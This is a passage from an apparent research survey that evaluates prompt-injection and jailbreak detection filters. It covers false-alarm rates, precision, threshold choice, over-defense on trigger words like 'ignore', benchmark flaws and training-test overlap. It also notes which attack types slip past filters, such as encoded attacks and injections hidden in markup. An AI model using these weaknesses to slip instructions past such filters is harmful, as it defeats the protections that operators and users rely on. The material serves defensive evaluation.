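The largest model did best and the smallest did worst, but performance didn't rise steadily with size in between. FLAN-T5-large has a higher AUC than FLAN-T5-base but finds 15 percentage points fewer attacks at a 1% FPR. Size also can't explain all of the improvement over earlier filters. InjecGuard uses the same DeBERTa base model as the PromptShield version that found 43.2% of attacks, so the training data must matter too, though some of the improvement probably comes from the similarity between PromptShield's training and test attacks.

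More training data helped the 8-billion-parameter model. At a 1% FPR, it detected 62.0% of attacks with 1,000 training examples, 89.6% with 5,000, 88.8% with 10,000 and 94.8% with all 20,000. The AUC rose only from 0.981 to 0.998, so the improvement would look minor from the AUC alone.

Training a detector on chats reduced its false alarms on chats but made it miss more attacks. Jacob and colleagues trained one detector with chats and one without, and set each threshold to give a 0.05% false positive rate on application data. The detector trained without chats found 70.9% of attacks, against 53.7% for the other. But it wrongly flagged 0.32% of chats, against 0.06%, which is 3,200 false alarms per million chats instead of 600. A developer protecting one application would reasonably prefer the detector trained without chats, while a provider that handles mostly chats would prefer the one trained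 with them.

### What a flag means when attacks are rare

A short formula gives a filter's precision at any attack rate. If a is the share of attacks, d the detection rate and f the FPR, then

precision = a × d ÷ (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. The attack rate is invented, but the error rates are those of the main PromptShield detector:

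| FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 948 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 878 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 653 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 475 | about 500 | 49% |

In a million requests that include 1,000 attacks, the filter raises 9,990 false alarms at a 1% FPR, more than ten for every attack it catches. A better detection rate would hardly help, because the false alarms would remain. Even if the filter caught all 1,000 attacks, its precision would be only 9.1%.

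Lowering the false positive rate (FPR) reduces false alarms, but each further reduction avoids fewer of them per additional attack missed. Going from 1% to 0.5% avoids about 71 false alarms for each additional missed attack, while going from 0.1% to 0.05% avoids about three. An operator who thinks one successful attack does as much harm as 20 false alarms should therefore make the first change but not the second.

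Shire and Kim made a similar calculation for their DeBERTa detector, which had an F1 above 0.98. Its precision would be 0.893 if one text in ten were an attack, 0.431 at one in a hundred and 0.070 at one in a thousand. Over the same range, the precision of a smaller detector based on DistilBERT would fall from 0.813 to 0.038.

These calculations assume that harmless traffic resembles the harmless test data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines what happens when it doesn't. The detectors in the study read the record of an agent's tool calls after a session instead of filtering the agent's input, but the arithmetic is the same. With attacks in 2% of sessions, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. Precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 when only the share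 of harmless sessions that resembled attacks was changed.

Published tests rarely show this problem. Abbasi and colleagues audited 11 evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share. Operators seldom know their true attack rate, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which addresses the same problem in deepfake defenses, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of rates.

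### Choosing a threshold in advance

An operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic it will apply to. Jacob and colleagues chose thresholds for their own detector and the competing filters using the test data. They acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data, and recommend that future studies do so. All the filters had the same advantage, so the comparison is still reasonably fair, but an operator who copied the thresholds might not get the reported FPR. A threshold that gave the full detector a 1% FPR on application data gave 1.61% on chats.

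Detection rates at the lowest FPRs are also imprecise. Even if all 24,000 test examples had been harmless, an FPR of 0.05% would mean only 12 false alarms, so the scores of a few unusual texts determine the threshold. Jacob and colleagues report that results at extremely low FPRs varied with which examples were randomly reserved for validation. The 47.5% detection rate at an FPR of 0.05% is best treated as a rough estimate.

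*PVDetector* (2026) sets each threshold on 100 harmless queries, allowing an FPR of at most 1%, and then tests on the remaining samples. Using separate data is better, but 100 queries are too few to establish a 1% rate. A threshold with a true FPR of 3% would flag no more than one of 100 harmless queries about a fifth of the time, and so would appear to meet the limit.

Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1, another common method, can give widely varying thresholds. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa model five times, changing only the random seed, and the best thresholds on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Goehausen and Sousa divided their data into five parts and got thresholds from 0.20 to 0.65, with an F1 between 98.5% and 98.7% each time. They describe these thresholds as tightly clustered, but the range seems too wide for that description. F1 barely changed in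 either study, probably because few texts scored in the middle of the range. If many texts in an operator's own traffic score there, two of these thresholds could produce very different numbers of false alarms.

False alarms add up across the pieces of a long document, so the operator also has to decide whether the limit applies to each piece or to the whole document. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives an extreme case, a 2,000-word document split into 402 overlapping windows. At a 1% FPR per window, the filter would flag 98% of harmless documents of that length. Keeping the rate for whole documents at 1% would require an FPR of about 0.0025% per window.

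False alarms add up for agents, because one task can involve many tool results. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran AgentDojo's correct tool calls without any attack and counted a task as blocked if a filter flagged any of its results. One filter flagged 30% of the harmless results, which would have blocked 69% of the tasks.

### When more false alarms are acceptable

Goehausen and Sousa justify their 1% limit as roughly the point at which users report alert fatigue and start to ignore or bypass a detector. That reasoning applies only to flags that interrupt people, and not all do. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives the example of a callback before a large bank transfer, which may justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls would. Checking only high-value decisions can also improve precision, since attacks may be more common there. An agent could,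 for example, run a sensitive filter before payments but not before every web search.

A flag can also trigger a second, more expensive check. In the example of a million requests, the PromptShield detector at a 1% FPR would send 10,938 requests, or 1.1% of the traffic, to the second check. About 9% of those would be attacks, compared with 0.1% of the original traffic. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless requests. The combined system would then catch 853 attacks with about 500 false alarms, which is more attacks and fewer false alarms than the first detector alone at a 0.1% FPR. The second check's error rates are invented, and it might do worse in practice because the harmless requests it receives are the ones the first detector already mistook for attacks.

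Sending only uncertain cases for review doesn't catch attacks that the first filter passed with confidence. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines this failure, in which a detector gives a real attack a low score and the rest of the system treats that score as evidence of safety.

In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which a fast filter allows a text, blocks it or sends it to a reviewer, the language model GPT-5.5. The filters were the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 and Jev, a commercial model trained to produce reliable probabilities. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks it missed at the default threshold of 0.5 an average probability of only 1.1% of being attacks. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each system had to send over 91.8% of texts to the reviewer, and it still wrongly flagged 41% to 46% of harmless texts.

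Those results are worse than an operator should normally expect. Attacks made up 88% of the test set, so reviewing most attacks meant reviewing most texts. Lan and colleagues had also set the reviewer to miss as few attacks as possible, and on separate calibration data it flagged 98.6% of harmless texts. A less strict setting would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. The workload would still be considerable. The counts imply that the system using the larger Prompt Guard 2 sent at least 31% of the harmless texts to the reviewer, even if it also sent every attack. That system averaged 3.7 seconds per text, compared with 0.04 seconds for the filter alone.

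### Results at a fixed 1% rate

Several studies from 2026 report detection at a 1% FPR, which makes it possible to set them beside PromptShield:

| Study | Source of the harmless texts | Attacks caught at a 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues | chats and application inputs | 94.8% (their best detector) |
| Shire and Kim | rewritten everyday prompts | 96.3–98.4% (two detectors they trained) |
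| Akinrele and Gowda | everyday instructions | 0–45.6% (classifiers they trained, with harmful requests as the attacks) |
| Liu | AgentDojo tool results | 0.5–82.2% (15 released detectors) |
| Lan and colleagues | almost entirely PIDS-Bench | 0.9–12.5% (Jev, two Prompt Guard 2 models and GPT-5.5) |

Within a single study, models can again rank differently at a fixed FPR than they do by AUC. In the test by Lan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had a higher AUC than Jev (0.897 vs. 0.871), but at a 1% FPR Jev caught 12.5% of attacks and GPT-5.5 caught 8.4%. Neither caught enough at that setting to be much use alone.

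Comparisons between the studies are much less reliable. The researchers who reported the two highest results tested detectors they had trained on related data, while Liu, and Lan and colleagues, mostly tested other people's filters. Liu also set the thresholds on the test data and says this favors the detectors.

The harmless texts, which determine the threshold, also differ. Shire and Kim measured the 1% false-alarm rate on everyday prompts, which their detectors rarely confused with attacks. Lan and colleagues took nearly all their harmless texts from the same benchmark, but included prompts that resemble attacks. If more than 1% of the harmless texts get very high scores, the threshold has to be higher still, and most attacks may fall below it.

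## Harmless text that filters mistake for attacks

When a programmer asks whether to ignore a warning in some code, ProtectAI v2 flags the harmless question as an injection. This kind of error, called over-defense, can also weaken detection, because operators have to raise the threshold for flagging text to avoid it.

The usual explanation is that classifiers learn shortcuts. Training labels show which texts are attacks but not why. If the word "ignore" is common in the attacks and rare in the harmless examples, a classifier can reduce its training loss by treating the word as a sign of attack, without learning to recognize an attempt to override instructions. A test set from the same collections won't expose the mistake, because its harmless texts rarely contain the word either. Sentence forms, such as a request to play a role, can also become shortcuts.

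### NotInject and the role of trigger words

To measure the problem, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIGuard*, introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts containing words that are common in attacks. The preprint, *InjecGuard*, describes how they built it:

1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and picked out words that ranked much higher among the attacks.
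2. GPT-4o-mini removed words with no clear connection to attacks. Three people with security expertise then rated the rest, and the researchers kept those with an average above 3 out of 5.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless texts with one of these trigger words, 113 with two and 113 with three.
4. The model checked the texts for injections, and people reviewed them.

The table shows the share of NotInject texts that each filter flagged, beside its average detection rate on two collections of attacks.

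| Filter | One trigger word | Two | Three | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 24% | 52% | 54% | 49% |
| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 10% | 7% | 20% | 53% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 4% | 14% | 21% | 79% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 28% |
| PIGuard | 9% | 11% | 19% | 77% |

A low false-alarm rate on harmless text doesn't show by itself that a filter works, because a filter that never flags anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter for harmful content, comes close to never flagging anything and misses most of the attacks. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two other general safety classifiers flagged no NotInject texts, while the most affected one, Granite, flagged 1.8% of texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. These models are meant to detect dangerous requests, so they are unlikely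 to flag a harmless sentence just because it contains the word "ignore".

ProtectAI v2's false alarms more than double when texts contain two trigger words instead of one, as the shortcut explanation predicts. But the texts with three trigger words also include far more technical questions and far fewer everyday ones. In addition, 84 of the 339 texts are multilingual, while ProtectAI v2 is English-only.

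Removing the trigger words is a more direct test. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, did this with the 113 three-word texts:

| Filter | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them | Ordinary safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% | 13.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% | 9.1% |
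| deepset's classifier | 87.6% | 86.7% | 65.9% |

The words account for most of Prompt Guard 2's false alarms on these texts and over half of ProtectAI v2's. They account for a much smaller share of Lakera Guard's. With the words removed, it still flagged nearly half of the texts, about five times its rate on ordinary prompts, so something else about the texts, perhaps their topic or phrasing, must be triggering it. Deepset's classifier flags most text regardless of content, so removing a few words could hardly help.

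The two studies also report different results for Lakera Guard. It flagged 20% of the three-word texts in *InjecGuard* and 58.5% in the later test, while ProtectAI v2's result was almost identical in both. Unlike ProtectAI v2, which is a fixed download, Lakera Guard is a commercial service that its owner can change at any time, so the two teams may have tested different versions of it.

### How PIGuard's developers reduced false alarms

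Li, Liu and colleagues call their training method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free". It looks for a classifier's shortcuts directly, so it doesn't need a ready-made set of difficult harmless texts:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way.
2. Run every token in its vocabulary through it, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the classifier flags points to a shortcut.
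3. Have GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of the flagged tokens.
4. Add these texts to the training data and train a new classifier from scratch.

The original training data came from 20 public datasets. The researchers also added 435 attacks that GPT-4o-mini wrote in 17 formats, such as email, HTML and spreadsheet files, because the public datasets contained few of these. *InjecGuard* reports what each addition did:

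| Training data | NotInject texts flagged | Other harmless texts flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| Plus attacks in 17 formats | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| Plus harmless texts with flagged tokens | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Adding attacks to the training data improved detection but made over-defense worse. Adding the new harmless texts then cut false alarms on NotInject by almost two-thirds. The method is called free because detection rose slightly instead of falling. Retraining from scratch was essential, since the existing classifier still flagged 31.9% of NotInject when the researchers only continued training it on the new texts. A standard method for suppressing shortcuts, applied to the classifier trained without the new texts, cut false alarms on NotInject from 35.7% to 13.3% but lowered detection from 76.0% to 65.5%.

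Adding more texts reduced false alarms, but the classifier also detected fewer attacks. With 500 added texts, it flagged 25.4% of the harmless texts in NotInject and detected 80.6% of attacks. With 2,000, it flagged 7.4% and detected 71.1%. The researchers chose 1,000 because it gave the highest average accuracy on the same tests they report results for.

NotInject is also a favorable test for this method because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the NotInject texts and the added training texts, following the same prompt with different word lists. A classifier could do better on NotInject partly by learning what such texts sound like. Results on data from other sources suggest that some of the improvement is real but the problem remains. The method reduced false alarms on the difficult harmless texts in PINT, a benchmark from the company Lakera, and the final classifier flagged 8.9% of them. On harmless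 prompts from WildGuard, a safety benchmark, it flagged 23.9%, hardly better than ProtectAI v2's 24.8%.

### CAPTURE

A trigger word may mean different things in different applications, so Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, built test texts for six applications: shopping, Covid questions, films, stocks, travel and Python programming. They started with real questions from public datasets and had GPT-4o write more, to reach 100 per application in each of the training, validation and test sets.

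Each test text begins with one of these ordinary questions, followed by a linking phrase that changes direction and then a second request. In the attacks, the second request is malicious, and GPT-4o rewrote the linking phrase to avoid obvious trigger words. In the harmless texts, the linking phrase contains trigger words from NotInject, but the second request is safe and relevant. For example, a traveler might ask for flights to Los Angeles and then for ones without layovers. The test is therefore especially hard for a classifier that relies on trigger words.

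Kholkar and Ahuja give the size as 1,274 attacks and 339 harmless texts for training, with 641 and 171 for testing and validation. Their percentages imply that there were 641 test attacks in each application, not in all six together. The ranges below cover the different applications:

| Filter | Attacks missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 15–31% | 27–82% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0% | 24% for Python, over 99% elsewhere |
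| deepset's classifier | 0–1.4% | 17–100% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 7–16% | 3–13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B as judge | 58–76% | 20–63% |

Two more results in CAPTURE look like evaluation mistakes. InjecGuard missed at least 98% of attacks and flagged at least 98% of harmless texts in every application except Python. A filter that is almost always wrong has separated the two classes almost perfectly, so its labels were most likely reversed, though that wouldn't explain why it missed only 36% of attacks and flagged 0.9% of harmless texts in Python. Another classifier, Fmops, flagged nothing in CAPTURE. It had flagged 94% of NotInject, and Liu left it out of a later comparison because it flagged every harmless passage from software documentation. If its labels were also reversed in CAPTURE, it flagged everything there, which would be consistent with the other results. Kholkar and Ahuja don't explain either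 result, and neither is good evidence about the filter.

CAPTURE also introduces a filter, CaptureGuard, which consists of three separate DeBERTa classifiers for films, stocks and Python. Each was trained on the public datasets behind InjecGuard and on CAPTURE texts from the matching application. CaptureGuard missed at most 0.15% of CAPTURE's attacks and flagged at most 2.1% of its harmless texts, but GPT-4o had helped write both the training and the test texts. CaptureGuard did worse than InjecGuard on data from elsewhere. It flagged 21% of the harmless texts in NotInject, against 12.7% for InjecGuard, even though its harmless training texts contained NotInject's own trigger words. On BIPIA, a collection of indirect injections, it detected 54.8% of attacks and InjecGuard detected 68.3%.

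### PIDS-Bench

The harmless texts in NotInject and CAPTURE contain trigger words by design, and language models wrote most of these texts. Shire and Kim wanted to know how filters handle prompts that people had written for other purposes. Their benchmark, PIDS-Bench, includes 1,472 difficult harmless texts from two sources.

The first 872 texts come from three public collections: 664 from LMSYS-Chat-1M (conversations with chatbots), 140 from OpenAssistant and 68 from Dolly. Shire and Kim selected prompts that mentioned subjects such as security, system prompts or instructions. They didn't use any detector's output to choose them, so the set isn't limited to known detector mistakes. The other 600 were written specially to resemble attacks, with 75 in each of eight groups, including security lessons, analyses of attacks, guardrail designs and role-play. A second annotator, who couldn't see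 the original labels, checked a sample of 200 texts from both sources and agreed with the first on 199 about whether the text was harmless.

Shire and Kim trained three detectors on 27,093 other texts, slightly more than half of them attacks. Two were language models, DeBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT. The third was a simple classifier that weights individual words and pairs of words. At a threshold of 0.5, and averaged over five training runs for the two language models, the results were:

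| Detector | F1 on ordinary test data | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Public-collection texts flagged | Specially written texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word weights | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the detectors give very high scores to many of the harmless texts they flag. In one DeBERTa run, 32% of the 1,472 texts scored at least 0.9, while 63% scored 0.1 or less. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1, looking for one that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher and flagged no more than 10% of the public-collection texts. No threshold met both conditions for any detector in any run. With F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest average false-alarm rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-based classifier and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

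The F1 requirement is strict, and an operator might accept a lower score. When Shire and Kim dropped it and chose the threshold using all 1,472 difficult texts, DistilBERT wrongly flagged 5% of them and still caught 78.9% of ordinary test attacks. That setting might suit a service that gets many security questions, but an operator would need labelled examples of the difficult texts to choose it this precisely.

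### Words, sentence forms and subject matter

The word-based classifier has readable weights, so it shows most clearly what causes the false alarms. Words such as "disregard", "system", "guidelines" and "hidden" count strongly towards an attack. Words like "disregard" appear in 22.7% of the public-collection texts. The classifier gave an attack probability of 0.85 to a defensive request, which asked for help with a system prompt that resists role hijacking.

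Sentence form also affects what filters flag. Shire and Kim identified which texts from public collections assign the model a persona, set up a fictional scene or ask it to run something. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of these and 24.7% of the rest. The difference persisted within a single group of LMSYS prompts, so it isn't only due to some collections containing more such requests.

The collection a text came from still affected how often it was flagged after Shire and Kim controlled for sentence form. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the LMSYS texts, 18.3% of the OpenAssistant texts and 4.7% of the Dolly texts. The harmless training data included rewritten OpenAssistant and Dolly prompts but nothing from LMSYS, which may explain some of the gap. DeBERTa may also have learned to associate a language model's tidy prose with harmlessness, because GPT-4o-mini had rewritten every harmless training prompt taken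 from public collections, while the LMSYS test prompts kept their original wording. Shire and Kim's experiments don't rule this out.

Formatting can make false alarms much more common. Shire and Kim changed 333 of the difficult harmless texts in three ways. DeBERTa flagged 72% of them when they put the text inside JSON (a data format that software tools often return), 80% when they surrounded it with other text, and 92% when they added an opening that resembled a system prompt. The last figure needs some caution because such an opening could make a borderline text look like a real attempt to give the model new instructions.

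An unfamiliar subject can cause either kind of error. In another test, Shire and Kim used 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks in each of four fields. DistilBERT did well on medicine and finance, but failed in opposite ways on law and code:

| Field | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100% |
| Law | 25.4% | 99.2% |
| Code | 2.9% | 43.5% |

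DistilBERT flagged a quarter of the harmless legal texts, which came from the European Court of Human Rights, although that rate varied widely between training runs. In code, it raised few false alarms but missed more than half of the attacks. Its overall F1 of 0.889 doesn't show either problem. The word-based classifier also flagged 25.2% of the harmless legal texts, but it detected 91.6% of attacks in code. A law firm and a software company could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which detector to use.

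### Whether extra training examples solve the problem

PIGuard's developers found that adding harmless texts to the training data reduced over-defense at little cost. Shire and Kim tried a similar remedy with a much less encouraging result. They added 419 harmless texts containing security language, similar to their specially written test texts but with no overlap, and trained both language-model detectors again:

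| Detector | Specially written texts flagged | Public-collection texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

F1 did not fall on the ordinary test data, but on the texts from the four specialist fields it dropped from 0.960 to 0.947 for DeBERTa and from 0.889 to 0.862 for DistilBERT. Shire and Kim's remedy looked nearly perfect on the specially written texts. On the public-collection texts, however, DeBERTa didn't improve, and DistilBERT's improvement was too inconsistent across the five runs to be statistically significant. Using 100, 200 or 300 added texts instead of 419 made no consistent difference, so adding somewhat more texts of the same kind probably wouldn't help.

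The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, false alarms fell sharply on test texts that resembled the added training texts. These test texts were NotInject for PIGuard and the specially written part of PIDS-Bench for Shire and Kim. In PIGuard's evaluation, the closest equivalent to the PIDS-Bench texts from public collections is WildGuard, where the final classifier still flagged 23.9% of harmless prompts.

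The two methods also differ in two ways, either of which could help a classifier handle unfamiliar prompts better. PIGuard's developers chose their additions by finding tokens that their own classifier flagged, whereas Shire and Kim's 419 texts covered security subjects whether or not they matched a detector's shortcuts. PIGuard's training data also contained about 61,000 harmless texts, nearly five times as many as PIDS-Bench's, from a wider range of sources.

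Shire and Kim did not test PIGuard or its training method on PIDS-Bench. They also did not add harmless examples from the public collections, which they name as the obvious next experiment. Their results show that adding one kind of text did not help with another kind, but leave open whether better-matched examples would work.

Training on closely matched examples would probably reduce these false alarms, at least in part. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested this with classifiers that read a model's internal activity. For many of the attacks, the training data also included the same tool output without the injection, and a look-alike with a harmless request in the same position and formatting. In one set of tests, this cut false alarms on new look-alikes from 95% to 11%, while detection of plain-text attacks fell only from 97% to 96%. In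 another set, false alarms fell from 81% to 10%, but detection of plain-text attacks also fell, from 89% to 58%. Matched examples can stop a classifier from using a shortcut, but it may have been relying on that shortcut to catch real attacks.

### Stress sets and ordinary traffic

None of these tests estimates how often a filter would raise false alarms in normal use. NotInject, CAPTURE and PIDS-Bench are stress sets, built from harmless texts that were likely to cause trouble. The DeBERTa detector that flagged 31.4% of PIDS-Bench's public-collection texts flagged only 1.2% of the ordinary harmless ones. An operator can combine the two rates if the share of difficult texts in the traffic is known:

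overall FPR = share of difficult texts × FPR on them + share of ordinary texts × FPR on them

If 2% of a service's harmless traffic resembled the public-collection texts, the overall false positive rate would be about 1.8%. For a security help desk with a 20% share, it would be about 7.3%. Both shares are hypothetical, and Shire and Kim don't estimate real ones. Where attacks are rare, most alarms would be false even at 1.8%.

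Filters can also flag harmless text that wasn't specially selected. Liu ran filters on 7,504 harmless passages from business emails, educational web pages and READMEs, the introductory documents that accompany software projects. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 9.4% of the passages overall and 24.6% of those from READMEs. The flagged README passages contained many HTML tables, badges and links but few instructions. When Liu removed the markup, PIGuard's rate on READMEs fell to 5.6%, and ProtectAI v2's fell from 9.8% to 4.2%. PIGuard's added training attacks included HTML, Markdown and tables, so it may have learned to associate markup with attacks. For a coding assistant that regularly reads READMEs, stripping the markup before the check would remove more than three-quarters of PIGuard's false alarms on them without retraining, but the check would then miss any injection hidden in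 the markup.

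## Attack collections, training overlap and document length

The choice of attacks in a test set can affect a filter's score as much as the choice of harmless texts. Public collections define attacks differently and vary in difficulty. Some overlap with filters' training data, and most contain only short texts.

### What each collection counts as an attack

HiddenLayer, a security company with its own injection detector, reviewed the public collections that testers commonly download. Several combine different problems under one label. The deepset collection's 662 texts include many attempts to get politically biased statements out of a model. HackAPrompt's 602,000 unlabeled entries come from a hacking contest. Many of them only try to make the model print one fixed phrase, so a filter can do well on those by recognizing the phrase.

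Researchers also describe the same collection differently. Qualifire's benchmark has 5,000 texts, 40% of them labelled as jailbreaks, but HiddenLayer found both jailbreaks and injections under that label. *CourtGuard* (2025) calls the attacks jailbreaks but uses them to test injection detection, while Akinrele and Gowda treat the set as an injection benchmark. A filter designed to ignore jailbreaks will lose points in both studies.

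Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the type of attack matters. The table shows the share of each type that four released filters flagged:

| Filter | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% | 0.4% |
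| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 4.2% |
| deepset's classifier | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 100% | 82.4% |

The mix of attacks in a test set can determine which filter detects more of them. At these rates, Llama Guard 3 would detect 62% of attacks and ProtectAI v2 only 4% on a test set split equally between harmful requests and indirect injections. If password extraction replaced the harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 would detect 21% and ProtectAI v2 54%.

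The perfect scores on password extraction are probably misleading. Nearly all the password-extraction texts come from Mosscap, a game in which players try to get a secret password out of a model. Fomin gave every text the same system prompt, telling the model to protect the password, and apparently passed it to the filters along with the player's message. Protect AI warns that its filter raises false alarms on system prompts, so the filter may have been reacting to that prompt. The benchmark can't rule this out because it has no harmless messages with the same system prompt. HiddenLayer also says that Mosscap contains harmless messages, but Fomin counts every Mosscap message as an attack. A filter that received only the players' messages and classified them correctly would therefore score below 100%.

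To check its opinions of the collections, HiddenLayer sent samples to three language models and counted refusals. The models refused HackAPrompt entries much less often than Qualifire's attacks, which HiddenLayer takes as a sign that the HackAPrompt entries are weak. But refusals measure jailbreaks better than injections, because a model has no reason to refuse a planted request to recommend a product, even if the injection works. HiddenLayer also points out that the most dangerous attacks cause no refusal because the model obeys them.

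### Overlap between training and test texts

A filter can also score well because its training data contains much of the test. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares its filter's training data with the benchmarks used to score it. It reports overlap for 21.3% of the 1,964 test prompts in Aegis 2.0, a safety benchmark, including 176 substantial word-for-word copies. Overlap was 27.1% for a Russian injection set but only 0.07% for an English translation of the same items, so a check that compares wording can miss test items that are translations of training data.

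*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) shows how much training overlap can affect a score. Akhi trained a DeBERTa classifier on 5,441 attacks and harmless texts generated from templates. The classifier was 100% accurate when a random tenth of the training pool served as the test set, but 70.1% of those test texts began with the same 50 characters as a training text. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a second test set of new documents and instructions, which included three types of attack missing from the training data. Flagging every text in that set would have scored 66.0%.

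The attack types missing from training account for most of that fall. The classifier still caught every attack of the types it had trained on, even with new documents and new wording. Among the types it had not seen, it caught 88.1% of attacks split into parts but only 18.2% of encoded ones. The new wording mainly caused false alarms. The classifier flagged 21.5% of harmless instructions addressed to a document's human readers, such as a request to correct a date.

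Adding 24 examples of split and encoded attacks to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test that focused on those types. But the classifier had partly learned to treat the format itself as an attack. On a separate set of texts in unfamiliar encodings, its false positive rate rose from 8% to 91%. All 24 additions were attacks, so nothing in the training data showed that encoded text could be harmless.

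A filter can score much better on its developer's own data than on other texts, as the classifier from the company deepset did in Akhi's tests. On the test portion of deepset's collection, it caught 59 of the 60 injections and flagged none of the 56 harmless texts. The other classifiers Akhi tried each caught fewer than half of those injections. On Akhi's own texts, deepset's classifier flagged every attack but also 332 of the 418 harmless texts.

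### Holding out whole collections

A stricter test leaves an entire collection out of training. Fomin did this with 18 collections containing about 105,000 texts, using a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activity. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test texts came from the same collections and 0.912 when each collection in turn was left out of training. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

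Accuracy on individual collections fell by very different amounts:

| Collection | Accuracy with the collection in training | Accuracy with it left out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (attacks and harmless texts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (counted as all attacks) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron emails (all harmless) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (attacks and harmless texts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The figures for the Enron emails mean that false alarms rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two columns use different samples from each collection, so small differences between them mean little.

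One likely reason for the gap is that many collections contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier can label a text correctly by recognizing which collection it came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source from the same internal activity, and it was correct 89.1% of the time. This can't explain the whole gap, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five collections that contain both kinds of text.

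Fomin found no attack that appeared in more than one collection, so copied attacks don't explain the gap either. The duplicates were harmless prompts shared between harmless collections, which would have made the held-out test easier. Fomin used a threshold of 0.5 throughout, but the best threshold for a new collection ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Recalibrating would recover only part of the lost accuracy, because the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was as low as 0.655 within single held-out collections. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data changed overall accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

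Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they retrained Prompt Guard 2. Retraining reduced the share of attacks it missed in their dataset from 59% to zero, but they appear to have trained and tested it on the same dataset, so it may have memorized the answers. When they changed the content of the attacks but kept the structure, the retrained model missed 85 of 100. They did not test the original model on the changed attacks, so it is unclear whether retraining made it worse at detecting them or just failed to help.

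Testers can reduce overlap but not eliminate it. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) deletes duplicates within and between collections and reserves nine collections for testing, but these contain only 376 attacks alongside 10,327 harmless texts. As an additional check, Goehausen and Sousa group texts that share about 80% of their five-character sequences and keep each group on one side of the train-test split. They acknowledge that this can miss heavily paraphrased or translated copies. They also think that the best-known public collections are almost certainly in the data used to train the underlying language models, an overlap that splitting the collections afterwards cannot remove.

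### PromptSleuth's three levels of difficulty

Even a new test set may contain only familiar kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues therefore built PromptSleuth-Bench in three tiers. The easy tier uses techniques from earlier benchmarks in inputs with a single task. The medium tier also has one task per input but adds techniques such as emotional appeals and impersonation. The hard tier combines old and new techniques in inputs with several tasks.

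They tested DataSentinel, the known-answer filter, and PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find and remove injected instructions:

| Tier | DataSentinel: harmless texts flagged (FPR) | DataSentinel: attacks missed (FNR) | PromptArmor: attacks missed (FNR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 3.7% |
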